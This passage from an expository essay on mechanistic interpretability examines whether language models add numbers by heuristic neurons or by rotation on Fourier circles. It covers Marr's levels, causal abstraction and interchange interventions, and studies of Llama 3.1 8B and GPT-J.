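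The circles may come more from ordinary text than from training on addition. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping only how often each number appeared overall, the peaks remained but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. They also trained transformers only on addition. Readable remainders appeared every time with numbers of up to nine digits, which take several tokens. They did not with sums below 1,000, where each number is a single token, although one of those runs learned to add. So a transformer can learn addition without the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe.

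The similarity is close among pretrained models. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that all had the same 63 strongest frequencies. The exact figure means little, because they chose the largest number with perfect agreement, but randomly chosen words showed no such agreement. However, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, report that OLMo 2 32B departs from the pattern.

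Even where circles are visible, they may contribute little to the addition. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, trained a subspace in each of two models so that swapping its contents between prompts would swap the answers. They then swapped only the 11 directions most closely aligned with the Fourier features. In Llama 3.1 8B, this recovered about 84% of the effect of swapping the whole subspace. In Gemma 4 12B, which writes numbers digit by digit, it recovered about 23%, and the remaining 11 directions alone recovered about 7%, so most of the effect required both sets together. The Llama figure needs some caution because those 11 directions overlapped only modestly with the Fourier features (a mean squared cosine of 13%).

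Better circular representations of numbers do not guarantee a general method of addition either. In an experiment in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), training made remainders easier to read from a model's state at the answer position, but accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits than those in training. Longer numbers are also harder to represent, so the addition procedure may not be the only cause of the failure.

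## Levels of description: which claims conflict and which do not

Nikankin and colleagues mostly describe neurons, while Kantamneni and Tegmark mostly describe positions in a subspace. One way to reconcile the two accounts is to treat them as descriptions of the same process at different levels, but whether this works depends on what a level is.

### An adding machine at three levels

Marr (1982), a vision neuroscientist, explained his idea of levels with a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine does and why. The machine adds because addition matches what shoppers expect from a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. These conditions define addition regardless of how the numbers are written.

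The algorithmic level covers how the cash register gets from the prices to the total, including how it represents the numbers and what procedure it applies to them. Cash registers usually use decimal digits, add the rightmost ones first and carry when a column exceeds 9. The implementation level covers the physical parts. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the cash register, without wires or transistors.

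Marr also pointed out that every representation makes some facts easy to find and others hard. It is easy to see from a number's decimal digits whether it is a power of 10, and from its binary digits whether it is a power of 2. Similarly, the circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, although they alternate on a line.

Marr's levels don't settle whether the two accounts are at different levels, with the neuron rules at the implementation level and the rotation at the algorithmic level, because researchers who apply them to neural networks draw the boundary in different places. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) puts neurons and circuits at the implementation level, along with the geometry of representations, which would include the circles. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde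 and Jaburi, 2025) reserves the implementation level for matrix multiplications and the hardware that runs them, which makes both accounts of addition algorithmic. The entry on levels of analysis in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also gives "a simple heuristic" as an example of an algorithm.

### Mechanisms inside mechanisms

Philosophers who study mechanisms use "level" to mean the relation between a whole and its working parts. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) note that Marr did not mean this, and Craver, in *Levels*, warns that mixing up the word's many senses creates false problems.

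Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use the example of a nerve cell. An explanation of a brain circuit treats the cell's firing as a simple activity of one part. A biologist can then explain the firing itself by a smaller mechanism of ion channels that open and close. There can be many such levels, and none is more real than the others. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a post on a philosophy site, criticises Marr and others for dividing explanations of the mind into just an algorithm and its implementation, when brains and computers have many levels of mechanism. It argues that Marr's additional computational level doesn't solve the problem.

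This sense of "level" fits Llama 3.1 8B quite well. The 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in layer 18 fall into groups, one for each period. A rule for when one neuron fires describes a single part. Each group's combined output places the sum at a position on that group's circle, and stating that position describes what several parts do together.

### The compatibility argument

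The case for accepting both accounts then goes as follows:

1. The bag of heuristics and the rotation describe different levels.
2. Accounts at different levels conflict only if the lower one cannot realise the higher one, meaning that the parts it describes could not carry out the process that the higher one describes.
3. Neurons that follow simple rules can realise rotation.
4. So both accounts can be true of the same network.

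The clean algorithm and the bag of heuristics are only partly descriptions at different levels. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who proposed the algorithm, also fitted a formula to each important neuron in GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues, who proposed the heuristics, also described the way they combine as "unordered". Both groups therefore made claims about single neurons and about what the neurons do together, and claims at the same level can contradict each other directly.

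For single neurons, the two accounts differ mostly in vocabulary. Take a neuron whose input is cos(2π(a − 2)/5), a wave with period 5. The input is 1 when a leaves remainder 2 on division by 5, 0.31 when it leaves 1 or 3, and −0.81 when it leaves 0 or 4. If the neuron passes on only values above 0.5, it fires exactly when the remainder is 2. Nikankin and colleagues would describe this neuron by the remainder rule, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it by the wave. A rule such as "the tens digit of the sum is 5" is also periodic, with a period of 100. Rules about ranges are harder to translate into waves. A wave with period 100 that peaks for sums of 150 to 180 also peaks at 50 to 80 and at 250 to 280, so it can't by itself explain a neuron that fires only for sums of 150 to 180.

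A higher-level account is false, and conflicts with the lower-level description, if the parts as they are actually connected do not carry it out. The transistors in a cash register could be wired to do column addition or to look up each answer in a stored table, so an engineer who knows only what transistors can do can't tell which method the machine uses. Marr gives the example of a bottle of gas, where physicists describe temperature and pressure separately from the particles and then try to show that the two descriptions are consistent. Causal abstraction provides a formal way to show this for neural networks.

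A description of a machine's parts can also deny something its algorithm requires. The claim that a machine consists of logic gates is compatible with the claim that it does column addition, unless the first claim adds that the order of the gates doesn't matter.

**Simple rules can implement rotation**, as an invented example shows. A layer could have one hundred neurons, one for each pair of last digits. The neuron for 8 and 4 fires only when the first number ends in 8 and the second in 4, and its output vector points to the mark for 2 on a circle with ten marks. For "18 + 4 =", only this neuron fires, so the layer outputs the position of 22 on the circle with period 10. Each neuron stores one fact, but together they turn the positions of any two whole numbers into the position of their sum.

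At the ten marks, this layer is indistinguishable from one that rotates, but the two could differ between marks. If an experimenter moved the position of 18 half a step further round, rotation would put the result half a step past the mark for 2. The hundred neurons have no rule for that position, so their output would depend on how sharply each one responds. This is one reason to be careful with the word "rotation" when an experiment has used only whole numbers.

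Feucht and colleagues provide a real example. On questions about the time of day, one neuron they studied computes two weighted sums and multiplies them. One sum is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. These two conditions are remainder rules, and multiplying the sums is the kind of operation that adding angles requires. The neuron's output is part of the arrow that points to the answer on the circle with period 5.

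Setting all 28 of these neurons to zero reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and setting the rest of layer 18 to zero left accuracy at 86%. On questions about hours, weekdays and months, about 17 of the 28 neurons had one weighted sum for each number. On bare addition problems, all 28 mixed the two numbers in both weighted sums. The researchers chose the neurons by where their output vectors point, without using Nikankin and colleagues' labels.

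Both accounts can therefore be true of one network. This is a modest result, because enough memorised rules can implement almost any process on a limited range of inputs. The argument doesn't establish whether both accounts are true of GPT-J.

### Five claims instead of two accounts

It helps to stop treating each account as a single claim.

| Subject | Bag of heuristics | Rotation | Can both be right? |
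| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single neurons | Most important neurons fire on a range, remainder or digit pattern | Most important neurons respond to waves in a, b and a+b | Yes, for many of the rules |
| Joint effect | Many small boosts give the right answer the highest logit | Some layers build the position of a+b and later ones turn it into logits | Yes, unless the order of the rules really makes no difference |
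| Intermediate quantities | Some neurons supply features to later layers | The position of a+b exists before the answer | Yes |
| Generalisation | Success depends on which rules cover a sum | One method should work for every pair of numbers on the circles | Not about the same sums |
| "An algorithm" | Absent | Present | Only if the word has two meanings |

The disagreement about generalisation has practical consequences. Nikankin and colleagues argue that no heuristic is likely to cover all possible results. They suggest that adjusting a finished model's activations may not be enough to improve its arithmetic, and that fundamental changes to training and architecture may be needed. A network that adds by rotation should be able to add any two numbers it has placed correctly on the circles, even if that pair never occurred in training. These predictions conflict, and testing a network on unfamiliar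 sums can separate them.

The rotation account also has a limited range. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested only numbers below 100, and a network could rotate those and still fail on larger ones.

### What "algorithm" and "heuristic" mean

Nikankin and colleagues contrast a robust algorithm, such as the vertical addition that children learn, with "a combination of many memorized rules". But vertical addition also contains memorised rules. A child who adds 18 and 4 normally remembers 8 + 4 from a table of one hundred one-digit sums instead of working it out. So parts that resemble rules don't rule out an algorithm, any more than logic gates do, and the difference between an algorithm and a bag of heuristics has to lie in how the parts work together.

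Following the same steps for every input is a weak test of whether a procedure is an algorithm, because almost any process is uniform at some level of description. The child adds column by column in the same order every time, but someone who looks up 18 + 4 in a printed table of all 90,601 sums of two numbers from 0 to 300 also follows a fixed procedure. A transformer likewise applies the same matrices to every prompt, whatever it has learned. The size of the table is more informative. The child needs only one hundred one-digit sums and a rule for carrying to add numbers of any length, while the printed table does not include 301 + 5.

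Correctness on all inputs also fails to distinguish an algorithm from a bag of heuristics. A printed addition table is right about every sum it contains, but looking up answers in it is the opposite of what Nikankin and colleagues mean by an algorithm. A child who sometimes forgets to carry is still doing column addition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats it as an open question whether an algorithm must compute its function exactly or may only approximate it when resources are limited.

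Marr observed that different algorithms "fail in radically different ways", which suggests that the kind of error is better evidence of the algorithm than the error rate is. A child who forgets to carry in 18 + 4 gets 12, which is 10 too low. GPT-J is also often off by 10, but these errors are no more common on sums with a carry than on sums without one.

The most useful criterion is whether the process produces intermediate values that later steps can reuse. The carried 1 in column addition is one example, because the next column uses it in the same way whether it came from 8 + 4 or 6 + 7. Looking up the whole answer in a printed table produces no such value. One can test for such a value by replacing it and checking whether the later steps work with the replacement.

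Feucht and colleagues took part of Llama 3.1 8B's internal state from the question "what month is six months after August?" and inserted it into an unrelated addition prompt. August is the eighth month, so the sum is 14. In over 60% of such swaps, the model produced the expected sum or that sum plus 100 (here, 14 or 114), and it never produced a month. When they inserted the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered February. Even for questions the model had originally answered wrongly, the inserted state yielded the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

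By this criterion, Llama 3.1 8B has at least part of an algorithm for addition, whatever its individual neurons look like. The result would be hard to explain if the model used separate rules that each lead from a question to its answer, but rules that jointly produce a sum for later layers to use would easily explain it.

"Heuristic" is just as ambiguous. It usually means a shortcut that often works but can go wrong, whereas many of the neuron rules are incomplete but never wrong. For example, an even number plus an odd number is always odd, so a rule that raises the logits of odd numbers in such cases is correct, though it doesn't single out the answer. Incomplete rules can also combine into an exact method. Only one number from 15 to 24 ends in 2, so a rule for that range and a rule for the last digit together identify 22. The actual neurons are less reliable than these rules, since some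 fail to fire when they should.

### One true decomposition or several

Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models, each suited to a different purpose. They criticise the search for a "One True Decomposition" of a network. One of their examples is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into many candidate features. Depending on the researcher's settings, it finds fewer, broader features or more, narrower ones, and there is no principled way to choose between the results. Researchers often see this as a problem, which it is only if a single correct list of features exists.

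Pluralism is most convincing where each description helps answer a question that the other is poorly suited to. When Feucht and colleagues switched off two neurons that respond to whether a sum is odd or even, Llama 3.1 8B shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers. Predicting this requires knowing what those two neurons do. To explain why GPT-J's wrong answers are so often off by exactly 10, we need to know the period of the combined signal, which is hard to see in a list of several thousand neurons. Pluralists can still reject a decomposition, since Williams and colleagues want researchers to judge each one by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and it can fail on all three.

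Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view, arguing that a network that generalises contains exactly one "ur-explanation", an ideal account of how its learned internal structures produce its behaviour. They adapt a well-known argument from the philosophy of science that it would be a miracle if scientific theories made so many accurate new predictions without being roughly true. By the same reasoning, an explanation of a network probably comes close to the ur-explanation if it correctly predicts the network's activations layer by layer and the representations it describes pass tests by intervention.

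The strength of this view is its attention to the steps between input and output. Column addition and a printed table of sums can both predict a machine's output, but someone who accepts both as explanations for that reason has not understood how the machine works.

However, the argument supports truth better than uniqueness. A list of activations and a position on a circle can both correctly describe the same state at different levels of detail, and no miracle is needed to explain why both succeed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what its user wants to do. They quote a maxim by Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They also allow that some ur-explanations may be "bags of faulty heuristics", so uniqueness would not by itself favour the rotation.

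The two philosophies disagree less about addition than they seem to. Under both, neuron rules and circles can appear in correct descriptions of one network, but the same neurons cannot both build a sum that later layers depend on and contribute to the answer in no particular order.

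## Causal abstraction: testing whether one description is realised by another

To tell whether neurons compute a sum that later layers depend on, we need to know how the network's answer would change if that sum changed. Causal abstraction is a theory for testing this. Researchers treat the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, make matching changes to both, and compare the results. Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, describes the core idea that computing a result in the detailed model and then translating it into the simple one should give the same answer as translating first and then computing in the simple model.

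### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, the values that each can take, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from other variables. A neural network already has this form. Its variables are the activations and the vectors in the residual stream, and its weights determine the mechanisms. An algorithm can have the same form with far fewer variables. For example, this model adds on the circle with period 5:

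position of a = 72° × a

position of b = 72° × b

position of the sum = position of a + position of b, without full turns

remainder = the mark closest to the position of the sum.

For 18 + 4, the two numbers are at 216 and 288 degrees, the sum is at 144 degrees, and the remainder is 2.

An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value and leaves all other mechanisms unchanged. If we set the position of a to 72 degrees, the sum moves to 0 degrees and the remainder becomes 0, although the input is still 18 + 4. If we set the position of the sum to 72 degrees instead, the remainder becomes 1. We could not make either intervention on a printed table of remainders, because it has no variables for these positions.

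### Intervening and translating

The alignment map, usually written τ, takes a state of the network and returns values for the variables of the high-level model. The map is easy to define for inputs and outputs, since the token "18" stands for the number 18. For an intermediate variable, such as the position of the sum, researchers have to propose which part of the network holds it and how to read it. The map may ignore most of the network, but definitions usually require every high-level value to correspond to at least one network state.

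A second map, ω, translates interventions. If i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching one on the high-level model. The two descriptions are consistent if, for every permitted i,

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the high-level model after ω(i).

We intervene and then translate on the left, and do the reverse on the right. The two operations commute if the order makes no difference.

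Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, introduced this condition for probabilistic models and called a pair of maps that satisfies it an exact transformation. They asked when two models are causally consistent descriptions of one system, and wrote that there is no such thing as a "correct" model. Under this condition, a neuron-level and a circle-level description can both be true, but the condition gives no reason to prefer one of several descriptions that satisfy it.

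Causal abstraction also limits what a description may leave out. Beckers and Halpern (2018) point out in *Abstracting Causal Models* that we can't replace three variables with their sum if two settings with the same sum have different effects. Likewise, two states of GPT-J that count as the same set of positions on the circles must lead to the same answer.

### One swap and a score for many

To set the position of a sum to 72 degrees in a real network, a researcher needs a vector that represents 72 degrees. An interchange intervention takes this vector from the network itself. It patches activations from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. It differs from ordinary activation patching in that a high-level model predicts the output of every swap in advance.

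*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates causal abstraction with a hypothetical network that adds three digits, x + y + z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the result at some location L, and then adds z. The test copies the contents of L from a run on the source input (4, 5, 6) into a run on the base input (1, 2, 3), for which the answer is normally 6. If L holds x + y, the copy changes its value from 3 to 9, and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. If L held only x, the answer would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it held the complete sum, the answer would be 15.

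This swap doesn't rule out every alternative, though. If L held y + z, the source run would put 11 there and the network would output 1 + 11, which is also 12. With (4, 5, 7) as the source, the network would output 12 if L held x + y and 13 if it held y + z. Testing a hypothesis therefore takes many swaps, including some for which rival hypotheses predict different outputs.

The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tested swaps after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts:

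IIA = number of matching swaps / number of tested swaps.

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), an IIA of 1 for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models, but a flexible enough alignment map can make a high score too easy to reach. If any variable scores below 1, the abstraction is at best approximate.

The score also depends on the choice of swaps. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction* that if the base and source are always the same input, the IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy. Rotation and a printed table would then score equally well as descriptions of GPT-J.

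Geiger and colleagues (2021) show that swaps, unlike classifiers, also reveal when a network holds a quantity without using it. In the three-digit example, location L may contain traces of z, but if replacing L's contents never changes what z adds to the answer, the network does not use those traces.

### Separate neurons or shared directions

In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, and no two groups overlap. If the low-level variables are neurons, the positions of a and b on the same circle would need separate neurons. A distributed abstraction instead assigns each high-level variable a subspace, so one neuron can contribute to several.

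Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why this matters with a network that has two neurons. It receives two inputs, each 0 for false or 1 for true, and should answer "true" only if both are true. Its neurons compute

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and the network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. It is right about all four inputs.

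Suppose neuron 1 holds the first input and neuron 2 the second. We take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and copy neuron 1's activation from the source run into the base run. In the high-level model, this makes the first input true, so the answer should be "true". But neuron 1 now contributes 0.60 and neuron 2 contributes 0.94, for a sum of 1.54, so the network answers "false". This mismatch refutes an exact abstraction under this alignment, but it is the only one among the 16 possible swaps of neuron 1, so the IIA is still 94%.

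The network fails the test only because of the coordinates we chose. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both. If we undo the rotation, the first new coordinate equals x₁ and the second equals x₂. Swapping the first new coordinate and rotating the result back puts the network in the state it has for (1, 1). The sum is 1.88, the network outputs "true", and every other swap matches too. A distributed abstraction is thus a constructive one after a reversible change of coordinates, which loses no information.

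In larger networks, nobody knows the right coordinates in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues proposed distributed alignment search, which keeps the network fixed and adjusts a rotation until swaps in the new coordinates produce the outputs the high-level model predicts. They tested it on a small network that compares two pairs of objects. The network should output "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural algorithm checks each pair, then compares the two results.

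The best alignment with separate neurons reached an IIA of 0.73 for this algorithm, where chance is about 0.5, while distributed alignments reached 1.00. Both figures come from the swaps used to search for the alignments, whereas *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes measuring IIA on new swaps. Even so, the gap is a reason not to conclude that a network has no algorithm just because its individual neurons do not match clean variables.

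A perfect IIA can also mislead about what a subspace holds. Geiger, Wu and colleagues' second test used a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. Judged by IIA, one subspace appeared to encode the relation between the two words, such as the fact that every taxi is a car. When the researchers divided this subspace further, they found that it encoded the identity of each word separately. The equality network passed the corresponding check, because its subspace for "the first pair matches" contained no separable record of the first object.

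The same mistake is possible with addition. A subspace could hold a and b separately, with later layers adding them. Swapping in the subspace's value from the source run would carry over both numbers, so the network would output the source's sum, just as it would if the subspace held a + b.

Feucht and colleagues found evidence against this in Llama 3.1 8B. On questions about months, swaps of the starting month succeeded more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, their success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, while swaps of the answer succeeded every time. This suggests the MLP combines the two inputs. The result for bare addition is less clear, because IIA for the inputs at this point is only about 60%. The researchers think the model may already have partly combined the two numbers.

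*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) shows that the constructive, interchange and distributed versions of causal abstraction are all cases of one consistency equation. It also defines a stricter version, in which each mechanism of the high-level model must match a particular arrangement of low-level mechanisms. For rotation, this would require an identifiable part of the network that turns the positions of a and b into the position of a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that part in GPT-J.

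### From the network to the sum in three steps

If one model is an exact transformation of a network, and a simpler model is an exact transformation of the first model, then the simpler model is also an exact transformation of the network. Applying the two alignment maps in turn gives the combined map. Beckers and Halpern prove the same for a stricter kind of transformation, which has to hold for every probability distribution over the inputs.

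Three operations are enough to build any alignment, as *Causal Abstraction* shows: leaving out variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. The chain from a network to the sum uses all of them:

| From | To | What the step does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | Neuron functions | Leaves out everything except the important neurons, and gives a formula for each neuron's activation and a fixed output vector |
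| Neuron functions | Circle positions | Merges the activations of a group of neurons into one position per circle |
| Circle positions | Sum | Merges the positions on all circles into one number, and treats small deviations from a mark as the same number |

Each step needs its own evidence. For the step from the network to neuron functions, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted formulas to GPT-J's important neurons, and these formulas preserved most but not all of the neurons' contribution. For the step from neurons to circles, Feucht and colleagues found that neurons whose activations repeat with a given period also write to the circle with that period.

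They tested the step from circles to the sum by directly changing the positions on the circles. For "What is four months after March?", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Changing the positions to those for 6 should make the model answer June. Such edits shifted the answers as intended on months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. But the researchers had to put the new positions ten times as far from the circle's centre as the originals, so they suspect that the circles alone may not fully control the later layers.

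*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proves that when the steps of a chain hold only approximately, the chain's total error is at most the sum of the steps' errors, provided that the interventions at the different levels are compatible. Not every intervention has a counterpart at every level. For example, setting the sum to 27 corresponds to a mark on each circle, but no whole number corresponds to a position halfway between two neighbouring marks.

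### Five neurons and one circle

An invented layer illustrates the step from neuron functions to a circle position. Let s be the remainder of a sum on division by 5. The layer already receives s, so the example concerns how neurons represent a sum and leaves open how the network added the numbers. There are five neurons, numbered k = 0 to 4, with

activation of neuron k = max(0, cos(2π(s − k)/5)).

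Neuron k outputs a unit vector at an angle of 72k degrees. The score for each possible remainder is the dot product of the total output with the unit vector pointing to that remainder's mark.

For 18 + 4 = 22, the remainder s is 2. Neuron 2 has an activation of 1, neurons 1 and 3 have 0.309, and the other two have 0. The outputs add up to a vector of length 1.19 at 144 degrees, which is the mark for 2. The other four remainders work the same way.

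We could label the neurons "promote 0", "promote 1" and so on, and call the layer a bag of heuristics. We could also describe the layer by a position on a circle. Both descriptions predict the right remainder for every sum.

Now we force neurons 0 and 2 to an activation of 1 and the other three to 0. The labels "promote 0" and "promote 2" predict a tie between 0 and 2. The neurons' full outputs lead to a different prediction:

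| | Score of 0 | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron 0 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Neuron 2 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| Total | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.500 | −0.500 |

The network answers 1, although neither active neuron promotes 1 most. Each neuron slightly raises the score of 1 and strongly lowers the score of the answer the other promotes most. In the plane, the two vectors add up to a vector that points to 72 degrees, the angle for 1.

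The activations and output vectors together fix the position on the circle, so the complete description of the neurons entails the geometry. The short labels contradict the geometry because they keep only the largest entry in each neuron's row. Nikankin and colleagues had the output vectors of real neurons as well as the rules, so any conflict with rotation may come from the rules alone.

The labels can also fail in more ordinary experiments. If we set neuron 2 to zero while the layer processes 18 + 4, only neurons 1 and 3 remain active, at 0.309 each. The labels predict a tie between 1 and 3, but the two neurons' vectors sum to one of length 0.19 at 144 degrees, so the network still answers 2, even though neuron 2 had supplied most of that answer's score. A similar overlap between neighbouring neurons could be another reason Llama 3 8B still solved so many sums after Nikankin and colleagues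 switched off the neurons that matched those sums.

Patching a single neuron can cause the same mismatch as forcing two. Suppose s is 0 and we copy in neuron 2's activation from a run where s is 2. Neurons 0 and 2 then both have activation 1, and neurons 1 and 4 are weakly active. The labels again predict a tie between 0 and 2, but the network again answers 1.

### Which interventions count

If we only permit swapping the whole layer's activations between real sums, the five neurons are always in one of five states. In each state, the most active neuron's label gives the same remainder as the position on the circle, so no permitted test can distinguish the two descriptions. If we also permit changes to individual neurons, some tests can distinguish them.

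The circle description also needs a rule for states outside those five. *Causal Abstraction* gives a standard way to build an alignment map for interchange interventions, but it defines the map only for internal states that some input produces. No sum sets neurons 0 and 2 to 1 and the rest to 0, so a map built this way assigns no position to that state. We can extend the map by reading the angle of the vector total and ignoring its length. This works for almost any activations we force on the five neurons, because the mark closest in angle always has the highest score. It fails if the vectors cancel out, as they do when all five activations are equal, or if the total points exactly halfway between two marks.

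Ignoring the length is safe here because the layer has only one circle. In a network that adds up scores from several circles, a longer vector gives its circle more influence on the answer. Two states with the same angles but different lengths could then lead to different answers, so a description that uses only the angles would no longer satisfy the commuting condition.

Beckers and Halpern treat the set of permitted interventions as part of a causal model. In one of their examples, 99 voters are split into three groups of 33, and a campaign can run two advertisements. The high-level model records only how many votes each group casts for the proposal and which side wins. Running an advertisement or fixing all 33 votes in a group has a clear counterpart in this model. Fixing one person's vote does not, because the group's total still depends on the other 32. Similarly, fixing all five neurons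 determines a position on the circle, but fixing one leaves the position dependent on the other four.

If we permit too few interventions, the condition is almost trivial to satisfy. Beckers and Halpern give an example with two unrelated models, each with one fixed input, where the only permitted intervention is to do nothing. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other.

A claim that both accounts are true of GPT-J is therefore incomplete until it specifies the interventions. To show that the accounts are compatible under both groups' interventions, researchers would have to use the circles to predict the effect of each of Nikankin and colleagues' knockouts, and use the neurons' full outputs to predict the effect of each of Kantamneni and Tegmark's vector replacements.

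## Networks in which rule-like neurons jointly add on circles

Researchers have come closer to connecting the two kinds of description in other networks than in GPT-J. To establish that neurons jointly add on circles, a study has to show what each neuron writes, that these outputs sum to the right position on the circle, and that the rest of the network uses that position. The evidence for Llama 3.1 8B meets much of this standard, and the evidence for some tiny networks meets nearly all of it.

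### From a subspace to 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues first looked for the sum without assuming that it would lie on circles. They used distributed alignment search on four tasks: questions about months, weekdays and hours, and plain addition of two numbers from 1 to 100. For each task, they drew 4,096 pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly, trained on 3,584 and tested on the other 512. They swapped states only at the last position of the prompt.

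For bare addition, a 16-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream held the sum just after the MLP in layer 18, with an IIA of 96.6% on the test pairs. The search was much less successful at locating the two numbers being added, whose best subspaces, just before that MLP, reached 61.7% and 63.8%.

The researchers then asked which neurons in that MLP write to the subspace for the sum. If the columns of R span the subspace and w is a neuron's output vector, its score is

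‖Rᵀw‖ / ‖w‖,

which is 1 for a vector inside the subspace and 0 for one perpendicular to it. Only a few neurons had high scores, and 28 of them, about 0.2% of the layer, were above 0.4. Feucht and colleagues chose this threshold by eye. They repeated the selection for the other tasks and got 26 neurons for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All but one of these were already among the 28.

The researchers then trained two linear probes for every period from 1 to 150 to read the cosine and sine of the sum's angle from the stream. The probes worked reliably for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The period of each neuron's activations matches the circle it writes to, which is good evidence because the selection had not used periods. The output vectors of different groups are perpendicular, so one group does not disturb another group's circle.

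For the question "What time is it four hours after 18:00?", the arrows that point to 22 come from the groups for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, while the groups for 50 and 100 contribute almost nothing. All four of these periods divide 20, so 2 and 22, both valid hours, share a position on every one of these circles. Something else must indicate the rough size of the answer. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

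The ablations support this too. When only the 28 neurons were left in that layer's MLP, most of the additional errors occurred when both numbers were large, as one would expect if neurons with long periods were missing. Without the 28 neurons, accuracy was 24%, compared with about 0.5% for guessing, so the rest of the network can evidently still do some addition.

Two of the 28 neurons look just like heuristics. One fires when an even and an odd number add to an odd sum, and the other fires only when two even numbers add to an even sum. Their output vectors point in almost the same direction within the subspace for the sum, but the even neuron's activation is always negative, so the two push the residual stream in opposite directions. A circle with period 2 has just two points, even and odd, on opposite sides, so the two neurons do this part of the addition by pushing the state towards one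 point or the other.

In their case, the two accounts translate almost directly into each other. The rules contain a detail that the circle leaves out, because the even neuron responds only to two even numbers, while the mark for "even" on the circle also covers the sum of two odd ones.

### Months lie on a circle that the addition does not use

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama does not answer "what month is six months after August?" by moving six steps around a ring of months, although earlier studies had found that language models place the twelve months on such a ring.

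If the model moved round the ring, four months after November should be as easy as four months after January. But Llama answered every question correctly when the answer fell in the same year, and only 55% of those where the count went past December. The ring's location and timing don't fit this explanation either. The researchers could read the ring from the stream at the position of the starting month. At the last position, where the model combines the month with the number, they could not read it reliably until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer had appeared there.

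The circles found at layer 18 are the ones for ordinary numbers, and none of them has a period of 12. The model adds 6 and 8 on these circles and later converts the sum, 14, to February.

A network can thus represent a concept on a clear circle and still use other circles for calculations about that concept. A plot of the months alone would have suggested an elegant algorithm that Llama does not use. Likewise, finding number circles doesn't show that a model adds with them until someone intervenes on those circles at the place where the model does the addition.

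Weekdays were less tidy than months. When the researchers copied the internal sum from a weekday question into an addition prompt, the model's answer was consistently 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 and not 1. Their steering experiments worked best with Saturday numbered as 0. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how the model numbers the days. They are confident that the same neurons do the addition, because ablating them also hurts the model's performance on weekday questions. Still, a high-level model faces an easier test when the researchers adjust its numbering after seeing the results than when they fix it in advance.

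On the other tasks, steering needed greatly enlarged circles and worked less evenly than the averages suggest. It did well on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Nobody has yet explained how later layers turn 14 into February. The study covers only one model, and Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that other models use the same mechanism.

The Llama study firmly establishes that a small set of neurons, some with rules that Nikankin and colleagues would recognise, jointly write the sum's position on several circles. The evidence is weaker for the form in which the two numbers reach these neurons and for how later layers use the result.

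### Clock and Pizza

Researchers can follow almost the whole computation in small networks trained only on modular addition. Modular addition gives the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. When p = 10, for example, this means adding the last digits of a and b and ignoring any carry.

Nanda and colleagues had found that small transformers solve this task by adding angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the method the Clock. The network places each number a on a circle at the point

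(cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p,

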